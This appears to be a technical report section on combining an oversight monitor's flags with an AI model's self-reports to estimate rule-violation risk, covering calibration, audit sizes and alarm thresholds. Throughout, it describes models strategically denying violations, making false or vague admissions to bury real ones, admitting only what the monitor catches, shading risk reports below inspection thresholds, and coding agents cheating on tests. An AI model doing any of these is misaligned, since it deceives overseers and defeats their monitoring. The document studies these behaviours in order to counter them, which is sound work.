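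In their illustration, a naive decision-maker collects data before anyone has a reason to manipulate it, and a regression gives the reports a weight of 1. Once that weight is in use, people start manipulating their reports, and a new regression gives a different weight. Repeated refitting might settle at 0.7, where a new regression gives 0.7 again. But the best weight might be 0.6. People manipulate less at that weight, so the reports are more accurate and a new regression would give 0.75.

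These rounded figures are close to the exact ones for the case where m is 1 and η and γ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The total error is then (1 − w)² + w⁴, in units of the variance of η.

| Weight | Lost information | Misused information | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (report ignored) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (after repeated refitting) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
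| 0.59 (best) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The naive weight is no better than ignoring the report. Refitting brings most of the improvement, and moving from there to the best weight reduces the remaining error by only about 9%. This second gain can be much larger when γ is lowest where η is highest, which for a model would mean playing down the riskiest tasks the most. In extreme cases, refitting is barely better than ignoring the report, while the best weight gives almost perfect estimates. The best weight can be above 1, because manipulation narrows the spread of the reports and the weight has to widen it again. It is always below the weight at which refitting settles.

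### Why refitting misses the best weight

A weight of 0.68 is exactly right for the reports people send in response to it. Lowering it slightly adds very little error from misusing the reports, because that error grows with the square of the change. The cut also reduces the loss of information, roughly in proportion to its size, so a small cut does more good than harm. A regression can't detect this benefit because it compares different weights on reports that people have already sent. If the decision-maker starts by ignoring the reports, successive regressions give weights of 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and then close in on 0.68. The fourth weight, 0.61, is nearly the best, but the next regression moves away from it.

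*Performative Prediction* (2020) draws the same distinction for prediction rules in general. A stable rule is the best for the data it produces, while an optimal rule has the lowest error once people have responded to it, and the two usually differ. Retraining may not even reach a stable rule. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the optimal value is 1/2 but retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This happens because the data change abruptly, which is common when decisions depend on a threshold.

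The company could get caught in a cycle. If it inspects every task where the model admits a violation, a strategic model stops admitting them. New audits then show that the model's reports are uninformative, so the company stops using them to choose which tasks to inspect. The model now has nothing to lose by admitting violations, so it starts again, and the next audits show that its reports are informative.

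### What commitment demands

Keeping the weight at 0.6 is difficult because anyone who analyses the latest data will find that 0.75 fits better, and the company has to reject that apparent improvement every time. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition makes this harder, since a bank that limits its use of credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. Two safety teams compared on last month's accuracy would face the same pressure.

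Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, proposes a go-between who sees the raw data and passes on only a score. The score underweights some features to discourage manipulation and overweights others so that it is still right on average. The decision-maker would like to react more strongly to the underweighted features but can't recover them from the score. In the company, one team could combine the monitor's score with the self-report and give managers only the resulting risk estimate. Inspectors would still need to read an admission to know where to look, but they could receive it after the company has chosen which tasks to inspect. Ball finds that results would be even more accurate if decision-makers committed in advance to how they will decide, but that requires more self-restraint.

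Giving the report less weight helps only if the model changes its reporting in response. Frankel and Kartik assume that people know the weighting rule, but a model would have to learn it from its training or instructions. If the model denies violations regardless of the weight, lowering the weight only makes the estimate less accurate.

There is good evidence that anticipating manipulation can work with people. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, built a smartphone app in Kenya that paid users if it classified them as, for example, high earners. They first used randomly assigned rewards to measure how easily people could change each kind of phone use. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and some people were much better at it than others. A rule that accounted for these differences classified people more accurately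 than a standard one. Revealing how the rules worked reduced the standard rule's performance by 17% and the adjusted rule's by 6%. To copy this approach, the company would need to measure how much its model's answers change when the consequences of those answers change.

### A cautious rule for the four cases

Manipulation mostly pushes reports towards denial. With yes-or-no answers, the company can therefore let admissions raise the risk estimate as before, without letting denials lower it.

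The likelihood ratio of a denial is (1 − a)/(1 − f), where a is the admission rate and f is the false-admission rate. With a at 40% and f at 1%, the ratio is 0.61. If the company can no longer rely on the 40%, it can assume the worst case, in which the model never admits a violation. The ratio is then 1/0.99, or 1.01, so a denial barely changes the monitor's estimate. An admission keeps its ratio of 40.

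| Monitor and model | Risk from past audits | Risk under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, admission | 92% | 92% |
| Flag, denial | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| No flag, admission | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| No flag, denial (silent case) | 0.39% | 0.65% |

If the model still answers as it did in the past audits, the rule overstates the risk. It predicts 60 violations in the silent cases instead of 36. Over all 10,000 tasks, it predicts 267 instead of 200, because it assumes that the model admits 40% of violations when interpreting an admission, but none when interpreting a denial. If the model has stopped admitting violations, 60 is the correct figure for the silent cases.

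| Brier score | Model answers as before | Model never admits a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from past audits | 0.0131 | 0.0180 |
| Cautious rule | 0.0134 | 0.0176 |
| Monitor alone | 0.0169 | 0.0169 |

The cautious rule does little harm if the model is honest, but it also helps little if the model is dishonest, because neither rule can recover the information lost when the model stops admitting violations. The cautious rule mainly keeps the company from being too reassured when the model reports no violation, which matters only if the difference between a risk of 0.39% and 0.65% would change a decision. If the company inspects tasks with a risk above 10%, it will inspect the same tasks under either rule.

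Suppose instead that missing a violation costs as much as 200 inspections, so the company should inspect any task with a risk above 0.5%. Under the cautious rule, the company then inspects every silent case. If the model answers as before, 9,253 inspections prevent losses equal to the cost of 7,200 inspections, a net cost of about 2,050 inspections. If the model never admits a violation, 9,277 inspections prevent losses equal to the cost of 12,000, a net gain of about 2,700. If these are the only two possibilities, the cautious rule is worth using when the chance that the model has stopped admitting violations is above about 43%.

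The cautious rule discourages manipulation less than Frankel and Kartik's lower weight does. On an unflagged task, a denial still gives an estimate below 1% instead of 20.5%, so the model gains almost as much from it as before. On flagged tasks, the rule can remove the incentive. If the company inspects tasks with estimates above 20%, a denial would have spared a flagged task from inspection under the old figures, but not under the cautious rule. The 0.65% figure still holds only if the monitor catches violations as often as before.

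### False and trivial admissions

Rewards for reporting can lead a model to admit things it didn't do, as they did in Golchin and Wetter's experiment. A strategic model could also use false admissions to hide real ones. Suppose the model starts admitting violations in 10% of good tasks instead of 1%. The company now has 1,060 admissions to inspect instead of 178. When it next updates its risk estimates, the estimate for a task with an admission but no flag is only 2.5%. If the company inspects only tasks with a risk above 10%, it stops checking these tasks, even though they include 24 violations that the model admitted.

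False admissions are easier to measure than false denials, because the company can inspect a sample of the admissions and count how many are wrong. It should keep doing so even when the estimated risk falls below its threshold. It can also require the model to say in each admission which action broke the rule, so that inspectors can check the admission quickly.

A trivial admission is harder to deal with because what it says may be true. In one case that Golchin and Wetter describe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported a highly severe instance of sycophancy but called it a "low-severity bias" that did not justify the burden of human oversight. Ozer and Nti found many partial disclosures among coding agents that had cheated to pass a faulty test. Some mentioned a "compatibility value" in the code, for example, without admitting that it violated the specification. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 18% of reports after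 cheating explained the problem clearly, but 61% disclosed it at least partly, so the admission rate the company measures depends on whether it counts partial disclosures.

It is safer to count an answer as an admission only if it clearly states the violation, and to treat vaguer answers as denials. Under the cautious rule, a vague answer earns the model no credit, but inspectors can still follow it up as a tip.

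### A range over honesty rates

The company could calculate the risk for several admission rates and report the whole range, instead of assuming the worst. Evidence from other models suggests that the range should be wide. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, agents running Gemini 3.6 Flash clearly explained 0% of their cheating episodes, and agents running Kimi K3 clearly explained 84%.

Rates can vary almost as much between versions of one model. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), Feng, Goodman and colleagues trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, changing only the random seed. The training rewarded only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures the model acknowledged ranged from 26% to 90%. Eight versions of a larger 32-billion-parameter model, instructed to report failures, acknowledged between 6% and 63%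 of them by the researchers' conservative measure. These models are old and were admitting mistakes rather than broken rules, so the figures are a reason for caution but shouldn't be used as the range for other models. The small model's extremes would give the following risks in the running example.

| Admission rate | Silent case | Flag, denial | No flag, admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65% | 22.4% | 0% |
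| 26% | 0.48% | 17.7% | 14% |
| 40% | 0.39% | 14.8% | 20.5% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 2.7% | 37% |

The table also shows a weakness of the cautious rule. If a model rarely admits violations, its admissions are less reliable too, because most of them are false. The rule keeps the risk after an unflagged admission at 20.5%, which is correct only if the admission rate is still 40%.

The company needs a single estimate rather than a range to decide which tasks to inspect, and it can get one by averaging the admission rates it considers plausible. This works because the silent risk falls almost in a straight line as the admission rate rises. If admission rates of 26% and 90% are equally likely, the silent risk is about 0.27%. That figure is reasonable for one task but misleading for planning, because all the tasks involve the same model and so share one admission rate. The company would expect about 25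 violations among the silent cases, when the actual number is likely to be near 6 or near 45.

### Varying the weight with the stakes

In Frankel and Kartik's exact case, the best weight falls from 0.59 to 0.33 if the stakes triple, and rises to 0.91 if they are cut to a quarter. The company could likewise give denials full weight when the model has little to gain by lying and no weight when it has a lot to gain. Half weight, which means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, would put the silent risk at 0.50%.

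*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a condition that could help set the weight. Suppose an agent gains V if a violation passes and loses L if an audit exposes its false report, while an honest report brings neither. If both reports take the same effort to write and the chance of exposure is p, honesty is the better choice when

p × (V + L) ≥ V

If the company inspects every flagged task, a typical violation has a 70% chance of being exposed, so L needs to be only 0.43 times V. If a violation is so subtle that the monitor flags it no more often than a task without one, the chance is 5%, so L needs to be 19 times V. Denials of subtle violations therefore deserve the least credit, even when subtle and typical violations matter equally to the company.

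The stakes in these formulas are the model's, and the company may not know them. A task that matters little to the company could be important to the model if its result affects later training. The company would also need separate audits at each level of stakes.

### Dropping the self-report

Ignoring the answers removes any reason to falsify them. In Frankel and Kartik's model, reports are perfectly accurate when nobody uses them. Unused reports do little to help a company that wants better estimates, although it could still ask questions purely for research.

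If the model answers as before, a company that drops its reports will miss the 24 violations that the model admits and the monitor doesn't catch. If the model never admits an actual violation, the company loses nothing by dropping the reports and avoids 93 needless inspections of unflagged tasks with false admissions. By the Brier scores above, dropping the reports beats the cautious rule only if the company is more than about 80% sure that the model has stopped admitting violations. The cautious rule is therefore the better default, unless inspecting false admissions is unusually expensive.

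### When an admission has consequences

An inspection may have little effect on the model, but an admission can also lead the company to retrain it or shut it down. The likelihood ratio of 40 comes from audits done when admissions had milder consequences, so it may no longer hold.

Rewarding accurate reports does not fully solve this problem. Suppose a model loses (q − p)² for reporting a risk of q when the true risk is p, but gains G if the report falls below the threshold for inspection. With a threshold of 10% and G = 0.01, the model does better by reporting just under 10% whenever the true risk is between 10% and 20%. Reducing G to 0.0001 narrows that band to between 10% and 11% but doesn't eliminate it, because the penalty for a small enough lie is always less than the fixed gain. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows the same effect in a system that selects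 the agents with the highest reports. For agents just below the cutoff, crossing it with a false report benefited the agent in every case without an accuracy reward and in 28% of cases with one. False reports stopped being beneficial only when the system also cancelled out the benefit of being selected.

Retraining can also reduce admissions without reducing violations. Suppose the company penalises the behaviour that the model admits, and correct admissions fall from 80 to 40. The model may now be breaking the rule in 100 tasks and admitting 40% of them, or breaking it in 200 tasks and admitting 20%. The company would receive nearly the same total number of admissions in both cases. The monitor could help distinguish them because it would raise about 565 flags in the first case and 630 in the second, unless the retraining had also taught the model to avoid flags.

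Even retraining unrelated to a model's self-reports can change them. Feng and colleagues continued training a half-trained model in ten separate runs that differed only in their random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the share of failures the model acknowledged ranged from 11% to 88% across the resulting versions. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers made this share more consistent across versions, but reduced the small model's success at the task.

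Developers can reduce the pressure to deny by separating the reward for reporting from the reward for the task, as in the confession training described earlier. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in. The judge that grades the confessions needs no record of what happened, so developers can include confessions throughout ordinary training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) goes further and trains the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its normal work. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the model behaves on its tasks.

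A similar argument supports protecting people who speak up. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a mathematical model of staff in Britain's health service, some of whom stay silent because supporting a colleague's report would incriminate them. Immunity removes that deterrent and makes them willing to speak up in more cases.

But if a company never acted on admissions, the 24 violations that only the model revealed would remain in the finished work. The company could correct that work without penalising the model for the admissions by retraining only on violations found through flags or random audits. It would give up 24 of the 164 violations that it finds by inspecting every flag and admission, or about 15% of its examples. Admissions would then not directly trigger retraining, but this protection is incomplete because a capable model may expect the company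 to look for similar violations after reading an admission.

Making it acceptable to report a problem can also prevent violations. Ozer and Nti added a sentence to their agents' instructions that told them to follow the specification, leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and that called reporting such a conflict "an acceptable outcome". None of the seven models cheated in the next 280 episodes, although five had cheated in most episodes before. The clearer instructions may explain this as much as the permission to report does, but in either case the agents had an honest way to finish the task.

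A developer should act on some admissions even if it has promised the model immunity. If a model admits that it broke into another company's systems, the developer has to stop it, even if later models learn from this that admissions lead to shutdown. The developer should then give no weight to later models' denials of similar conduct until new audits measure how reliable those denials are.

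## Testing the estimate and keeping it valid

The company's table gives a risk of 92% when the monitor flags a task and the model admits to a problem, and 0.39% when neither happens. The company estimated both figures from past audits, so their agreement with those audits is weak evidence that they are accurate. It has to check them against tasks it didn't use to estimate them, and again when the work or the model changes.

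### Calibration on new audits

To test calibration, the company audits a later batch of tasks or sets some audited tasks aside before fitting the table. It then compares the number of violations it finds in each of the four cases with the number the table predicts. If the model attempted the same task several times, those attempts should all be used for fitting or all for testing, because testing on near copies of the fitted tasks makes the table look more accurate than it is.

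Suppose the new audits include 200 tasks where the monitor raised a flag and the model denied a violation, and the estimated risk for such tasks is 14.8%. If the estimate is right, the company should find about 30 violations, and the count should fall between 20 and 40 about 95% of the time. A count outside that range suggests the estimate is wrong, but two errors that cancel out could still produce a count inside it.

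| Type of task | Audited | Violations predicted | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 120 | 18 | 6 |
| Difficult | 80 | 12 | 24 |
| All | 200 | 30 | 30 |

The total is exactly right, but the real risk is about 5% for routine tasks and 30% for difficult ones. Both rates differ from the estimate by too much to be chance, so the two task types need separate estimates. If the company tests twenty task types, about one will fail by chance, so it should confirm a failure with further audits before changing the table.

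### Whether the self-report earns its place

In the running example, adding the self-report raises resolution from 0.0027 to 0.0065. But resolution is a poor test in a small sample, because chance differences between groups increase it. A safer test is to fit one rule with the monitor alone and another with both sources, then compare their Brier scores on the same new audits.

The combined rule should score better by about 0.004. With 500 random audits, the standard error of that difference would be more than half its size. The company would need roughly 1,200 audits to have an 80% chance of a clear result. If adding the self-report doesn't improve the score on new tasks, it isn't worth including, even if it seemed to help on the old ones.

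The comparison is fair only if the monitor is as good as the company can reasonably make it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies a similar condition to activation probes, crediting a probe with added predictive value only if it improves on a competitive method that uses the information visible at the same moment. If the company's monitor reads only final answers, a self-report may look valuable because it mentions a deleted file that any monitor with access to the log would have detected. It would then be better to give the monitor the log, since the log records the deletion whether or not the model reports it.

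### Fresh actions and reasons to deny

The easiest way for the company to test a self-report is to show the model stored transcripts whose violations it already knows and ask the usual question. But models judge stored work more accurately than work they have just done, and Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who use stored transcripts to choose a threshold may miss their target detection rate.

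Suppose the model admits 60% of the violations in stored transcripts but only 40% of those in its fresh work. A table built from the stored transcripts would put the silent risk at 0.26% instead of 0.39%. The company should ask the same question in both settings, and a clearly lower admission rate or AUROC on fresh work means that the stored results don't apply there. Stored examples are still useful for quick weekly checks, because they take little effort to run and a sudden change in the answers shows that the model or the question has changed.

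A model could pass all these tests because it faced no penalty for admitting violations, so the company also needs a test that includes one. In a simple version of the earlier test for strategic reporting, the company tells the model, in a random half of the test tasks, that people will reject its work if it admits a violation. The model fails if it admits violations less often in that half. With about 65 known violations in each half, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the admission rate from 40% to 20%.

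A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a capable model may recognise the test. After a failure, the company should either use the lower admission rate wherever the model has a similar reason to deny, or adopt the cautious rule, under which denials no longer lower the estimate.

### How many silent cases to audit

The estimate for silent cases is the hardest to check, because almost every audit finds nothing. If the company audits n of them and finds no violation, the 95% upper limit on the risk is the value r for which

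(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

This is close to 3/n. The last column below applies the limit to the 9,253 silent cases in the running example.

| Silent cases audited, none bad | 95% upper limit on the risk | Violations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 270 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

Even if 1,000 audits found no violations, 28 could remain undetected. At a risk of 0.39%, the company should find about four violations in 1,000 silent cases, and it would find none only 2% of the time.

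A more practical question is whether the silent risk is still 0.39% or has risen to 0.65%, as it would if the model stopped admitting violations. Let p₀ be the lower risk and p₁ the higher one. The number of audits needed is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing the higher risk. The company would need about 4,300 audits, nearly half of all the silent cases. It would expect to find 17 violations at the lower risk and 28 at the higher one, and it would conclude that the risk had risen if it found 24 or more. At 500 a month, the audits would take almost nine months, and the company might well have replaced the model by then.

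Inspecting flagged tasks is a much faster way to check whether the model still admits violations, because more than a fifth of them are bad. If the admission rate is still 40%, the chance that the model admits none of six confirmed violations is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The company would need to inspect about 27 flagged tasks to find six violations. A smaller fall, from 40% to 20%, is harder to detect and would take about 33 confirmed violations, from around 150 flagged tasks.

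However, a strategic model might admit only what the monitor catches. It would then pass this check even if the risk in silent cases rose. The company still needs to keep sampling silent cases at random, although the sample will reveal a change slowly.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose the company moves the same model and monitor to easier work, where only 0.2% of tasks are bad. If the error rates stay the same, so do the likelihood ratios, but the starting odds fall from 1:49 to 1:499.

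| Monitor and model | Likelihood ratio | Risk at a 2% base rate | Risk at a 0.2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, admission | 560 | 92% | 53% |
| Flag, denial | 8.5 | 14.8% | 1.7% |
| No flag, admission | 12.6 | 20.5% | 2.5% |
| Silent case | 0.19 | 0.39% | 0.04% |

The old table would predict 140 violations in 10,000 of the new tasks, but there are only about 20. If the table predicts too many violations in all four cases, that suggests the base rate has changed. If only one or two cases are wrong, the error rates are more likely to be the cause.

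The company can estimate the new base rate from the share of tasks flagged, using the formula given earlier for imperfect reviewers, but this works badly here. Nearly all of the monitor's roughly 513 flags would be false alarms, and chance variation in their number alone would make the estimate uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points either way. The company could tell that the base rate had dropped well below 2%, but not whether it was 0.2% or 0.6%.

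Inspecting the flagged tasks gives a better answer. The company would find about 14 violations, and since the monitor catches 70% of them, the total should be 14/0.70 = 20. If the 70% were exact, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate would be roughly 0.11% to 0.34%. But in the earlier audit, the monitor's detection rate could have been anywhere from 46% to 92%, and using those figures instead of 70% gives a base rate of 0.30% or 0.15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the new data.

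### New versions need new error rates

A new version of the model can change the base rate and all the error rates at once. The monitor's error rates may change even if the monitor itself doesn't, because they depend on which model's work it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with AI judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler used Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is zero for a judge that guesses and 0.65 for the company's monitor.

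The judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.67 for one model's answers and 0.64 for the other's in mathematics, but 0.53 and 0.18 in biology. Assuming that a judge has the same error rates for both models can produce estimates that rank them in the wrong order with apparent confidence, as happened in the study. The error grows as J shrinks, because the correction divides by J.

The company could make the same mistake when it compares two versions of its model. Suppose the new version also breaks the rule in 2% of tasks, but less visibly, so that the monitor flags only 50% of its violations. The share of tasks flagged falls from 6.3% to 5.9%. With the monitor's old error rates, the formula gives a base rate of 1.4%, so violations appear to have fallen by almost a third.

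Probes are especially vulnerable to model updates because they read the internals that training changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models and left the probes unchanged while the models went through twelve kinds of update. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computation, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases.

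The change in AUROC also understated the practical damage. For a probe that detects high-stakes requests, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014 across all updates, but the share of such requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Most of the lost performance was recoverable. In a targeted set of tests, realigning the updated model's activations repaired all 111 of the degraded probes that needed it, without any newly labelled examples. Duan recommends running a new check after fine-tuning by default.

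No comparable repair exists for self-reports. Feng and colleagues found that admission rates can vary widely even between training runs of one model. After an update, the company should start by inspecting flagged tasks, which quickly shows whether the model still admits the violations that the monitor catches. The company should not lower its risk estimate on the basis of denials until it has finished those inspections and audited some silent cases. It should also run at least a small new audit after any change to the wording of the question, the monitor's instructions or the model's tools.

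### From a risk to a decision

Let F be the cost of inspecting a good task needlessly and M the cost of letting a bad one through. If the risk is r, inspecting costs (1 − r) × F on average and not inspecting costs r × M. The company should therefore inspect when r is above

F / (F + M)

The 10% threshold used in earlier examples applies when a miss costs nine times as much as a needless inspection. Every threshold between 0.39% and 14.8% selects the same 747 tasks, those with a flag or an admission, so the company makes the same decisions if a miss costs anywhere from 6 to 250 times as much as a needless inspection. It needs to estimate the costs carefully only if the ratio is near either end of that range.

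The harm from a missed violation also varies by task. A violation in payment software may do a hundred times as much harm as one in an internal report, so the company can use a lower threshold for payment software without changing how it estimates the risk.

This method depends on calibrated risks, so an outdated base rate leads to bad decisions. At a base rate of 0.2% and a threshold of 10%, only tasks with both a flag and an admission are worth inspecting. A company that kept using the old table would inspect about 600 more tasks and find only 11 more violations. If catching a violation is worth nine inspections, those 11 would justify only about 100 inspections.

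### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some companies can't put a price on a miss, or don't trust their probabilities. They can instead choose a tolerable error rate and let audited cases set the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this approach on monitors that score an output step by step and raise an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. Their simplest method, conformal risk control, takes a sample of audited good cases and finds the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

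(false alarms in the sample + 1) / (good cases in the sample + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest false-alarm rate the company will accept. The added 1s account for the next, unseen case. The false-alarm rate is then at most ε on average over the samples the company might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε for all but a small, preset share of possible samples, but it usually needs more data and catches fewer bad cases.

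Both versions work with uncalibrated scores, as long as the audited cases are drawn from the same mix as future ones. The company can use its risk estimate as the score. Suppose it has audited 1,000 randomly chosen good tasks.

| Inspect tasks with an estimated risk of at least | False alarms in the sample | Left side of the formula | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0 or 1 | 0.1–0.2% | 28% |
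| 20.5% | 10 | 1.1% | 40% |
| 14.8% | 60 | 6.1% | 82% |
| 0.39% | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

If the company allows 5% false alarms, it can inspect only tasks with an admission, which catches 40% of violations. Allowing 7% raises that to 82%. The estimate has only four values, so there is no threshold between these two. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of agent failures from the steps taken so far, had a worse version of this problem. It sorted cases into a limited number of risk levels, and with a 10% allowance, 25 of 48 runs raised no alert on any test case. Successful cases had reached the highest level so often that alerting even at that level alone would have exceeded the allowance. Using the monitor's full score instead of a yes or no would give the company more thresholds to choose from.

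In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the method kept false alarms within the chosen limits. In one test, an outside model scored each step of solutions to mathematics problems. The simple threshold caught wrong answers about halfway through, while a more complex method that accumulated statistical evidence caught more of them but much later. The monitors' detection rate depended mainly on the score they used. They caught nearly all harmful outputs with a scorer trained for the dataset, but less than 80% with a general-purpose scorer on another dataset.

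The researchers also replaced the outside scorer with the probabilities that the answering model assigned to its own words. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to around 50%. This is another reason to test a model's own signals before relying on them, although these probabilities are not self-reports, since nobody asked the model to report them.

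Companies that worry more about misses can limit those instead by counting misses among audited bad cases in the same formula. The researchers tried this on the mathematics problems, and it kept misses within the limit but raised more false alarms. When violations are rare, it is hard to find enough of them. To promise a miss rate of at most 1%, the company needs at least 99 audited violations, none of them missed. At a base rate of 2%, finding that many takes about 5,000 random audits.

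The guarantee fails if future cases differ from the audited ones. Gao tested thresholds on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. Thresholds intended to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new cases. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 bad cases at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Testing a threshold therefore requires measuring how many bad cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises on new tasks, even when the AUROC is high.

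The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case and counted an alarm on any safe attempt as a false alarm. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the group has a 40% chance. For the same reason, a company whose monitor scores every step has to set its threshold using whole tasks. It also can't count ten steps from one task as ten separate tasks in its sample. Gao calculates that a company needs at least 59 independent good cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%.

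A guarantee on false alarms can also hold while the monitoring becomes useless. With the 5% allowance in the running example, the company inspects only tasks with an admission. If the model stops admitting real violations, the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, within the allowance, but the company no longer catches any violations. And because the guarantee limits only the average rate, the rate can be much higher for some types of task. If 80% of good tasks are routine with a 1% false-alarm rate and the rest are difficult with a 21% rate, the overall rate is 5%.

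### What to publish beside the number

Someone who reads "0.39%" can judge it only if the company also publishes:

- the event, the time window, and what counts as an admission
- the versions of the model and monitor, the exact question, and the dates of the audits
- the share of tasks that the monitor failed to score or the model failed to answer about
- the base rate and how the company estimated it
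- the number of audited tasks and violations in each of the four cases, and how the company chose which tasks to audit
- predicted and observed violations on new audits, by type of task
- Brier scores on those audits with and without the self-report
- admission and false-admission rates on fresh work, including when the model had a reason to deny
- the 95% upper limit on the risk in silent cases
- the inspection threshold, and the costs or error allowance behind it
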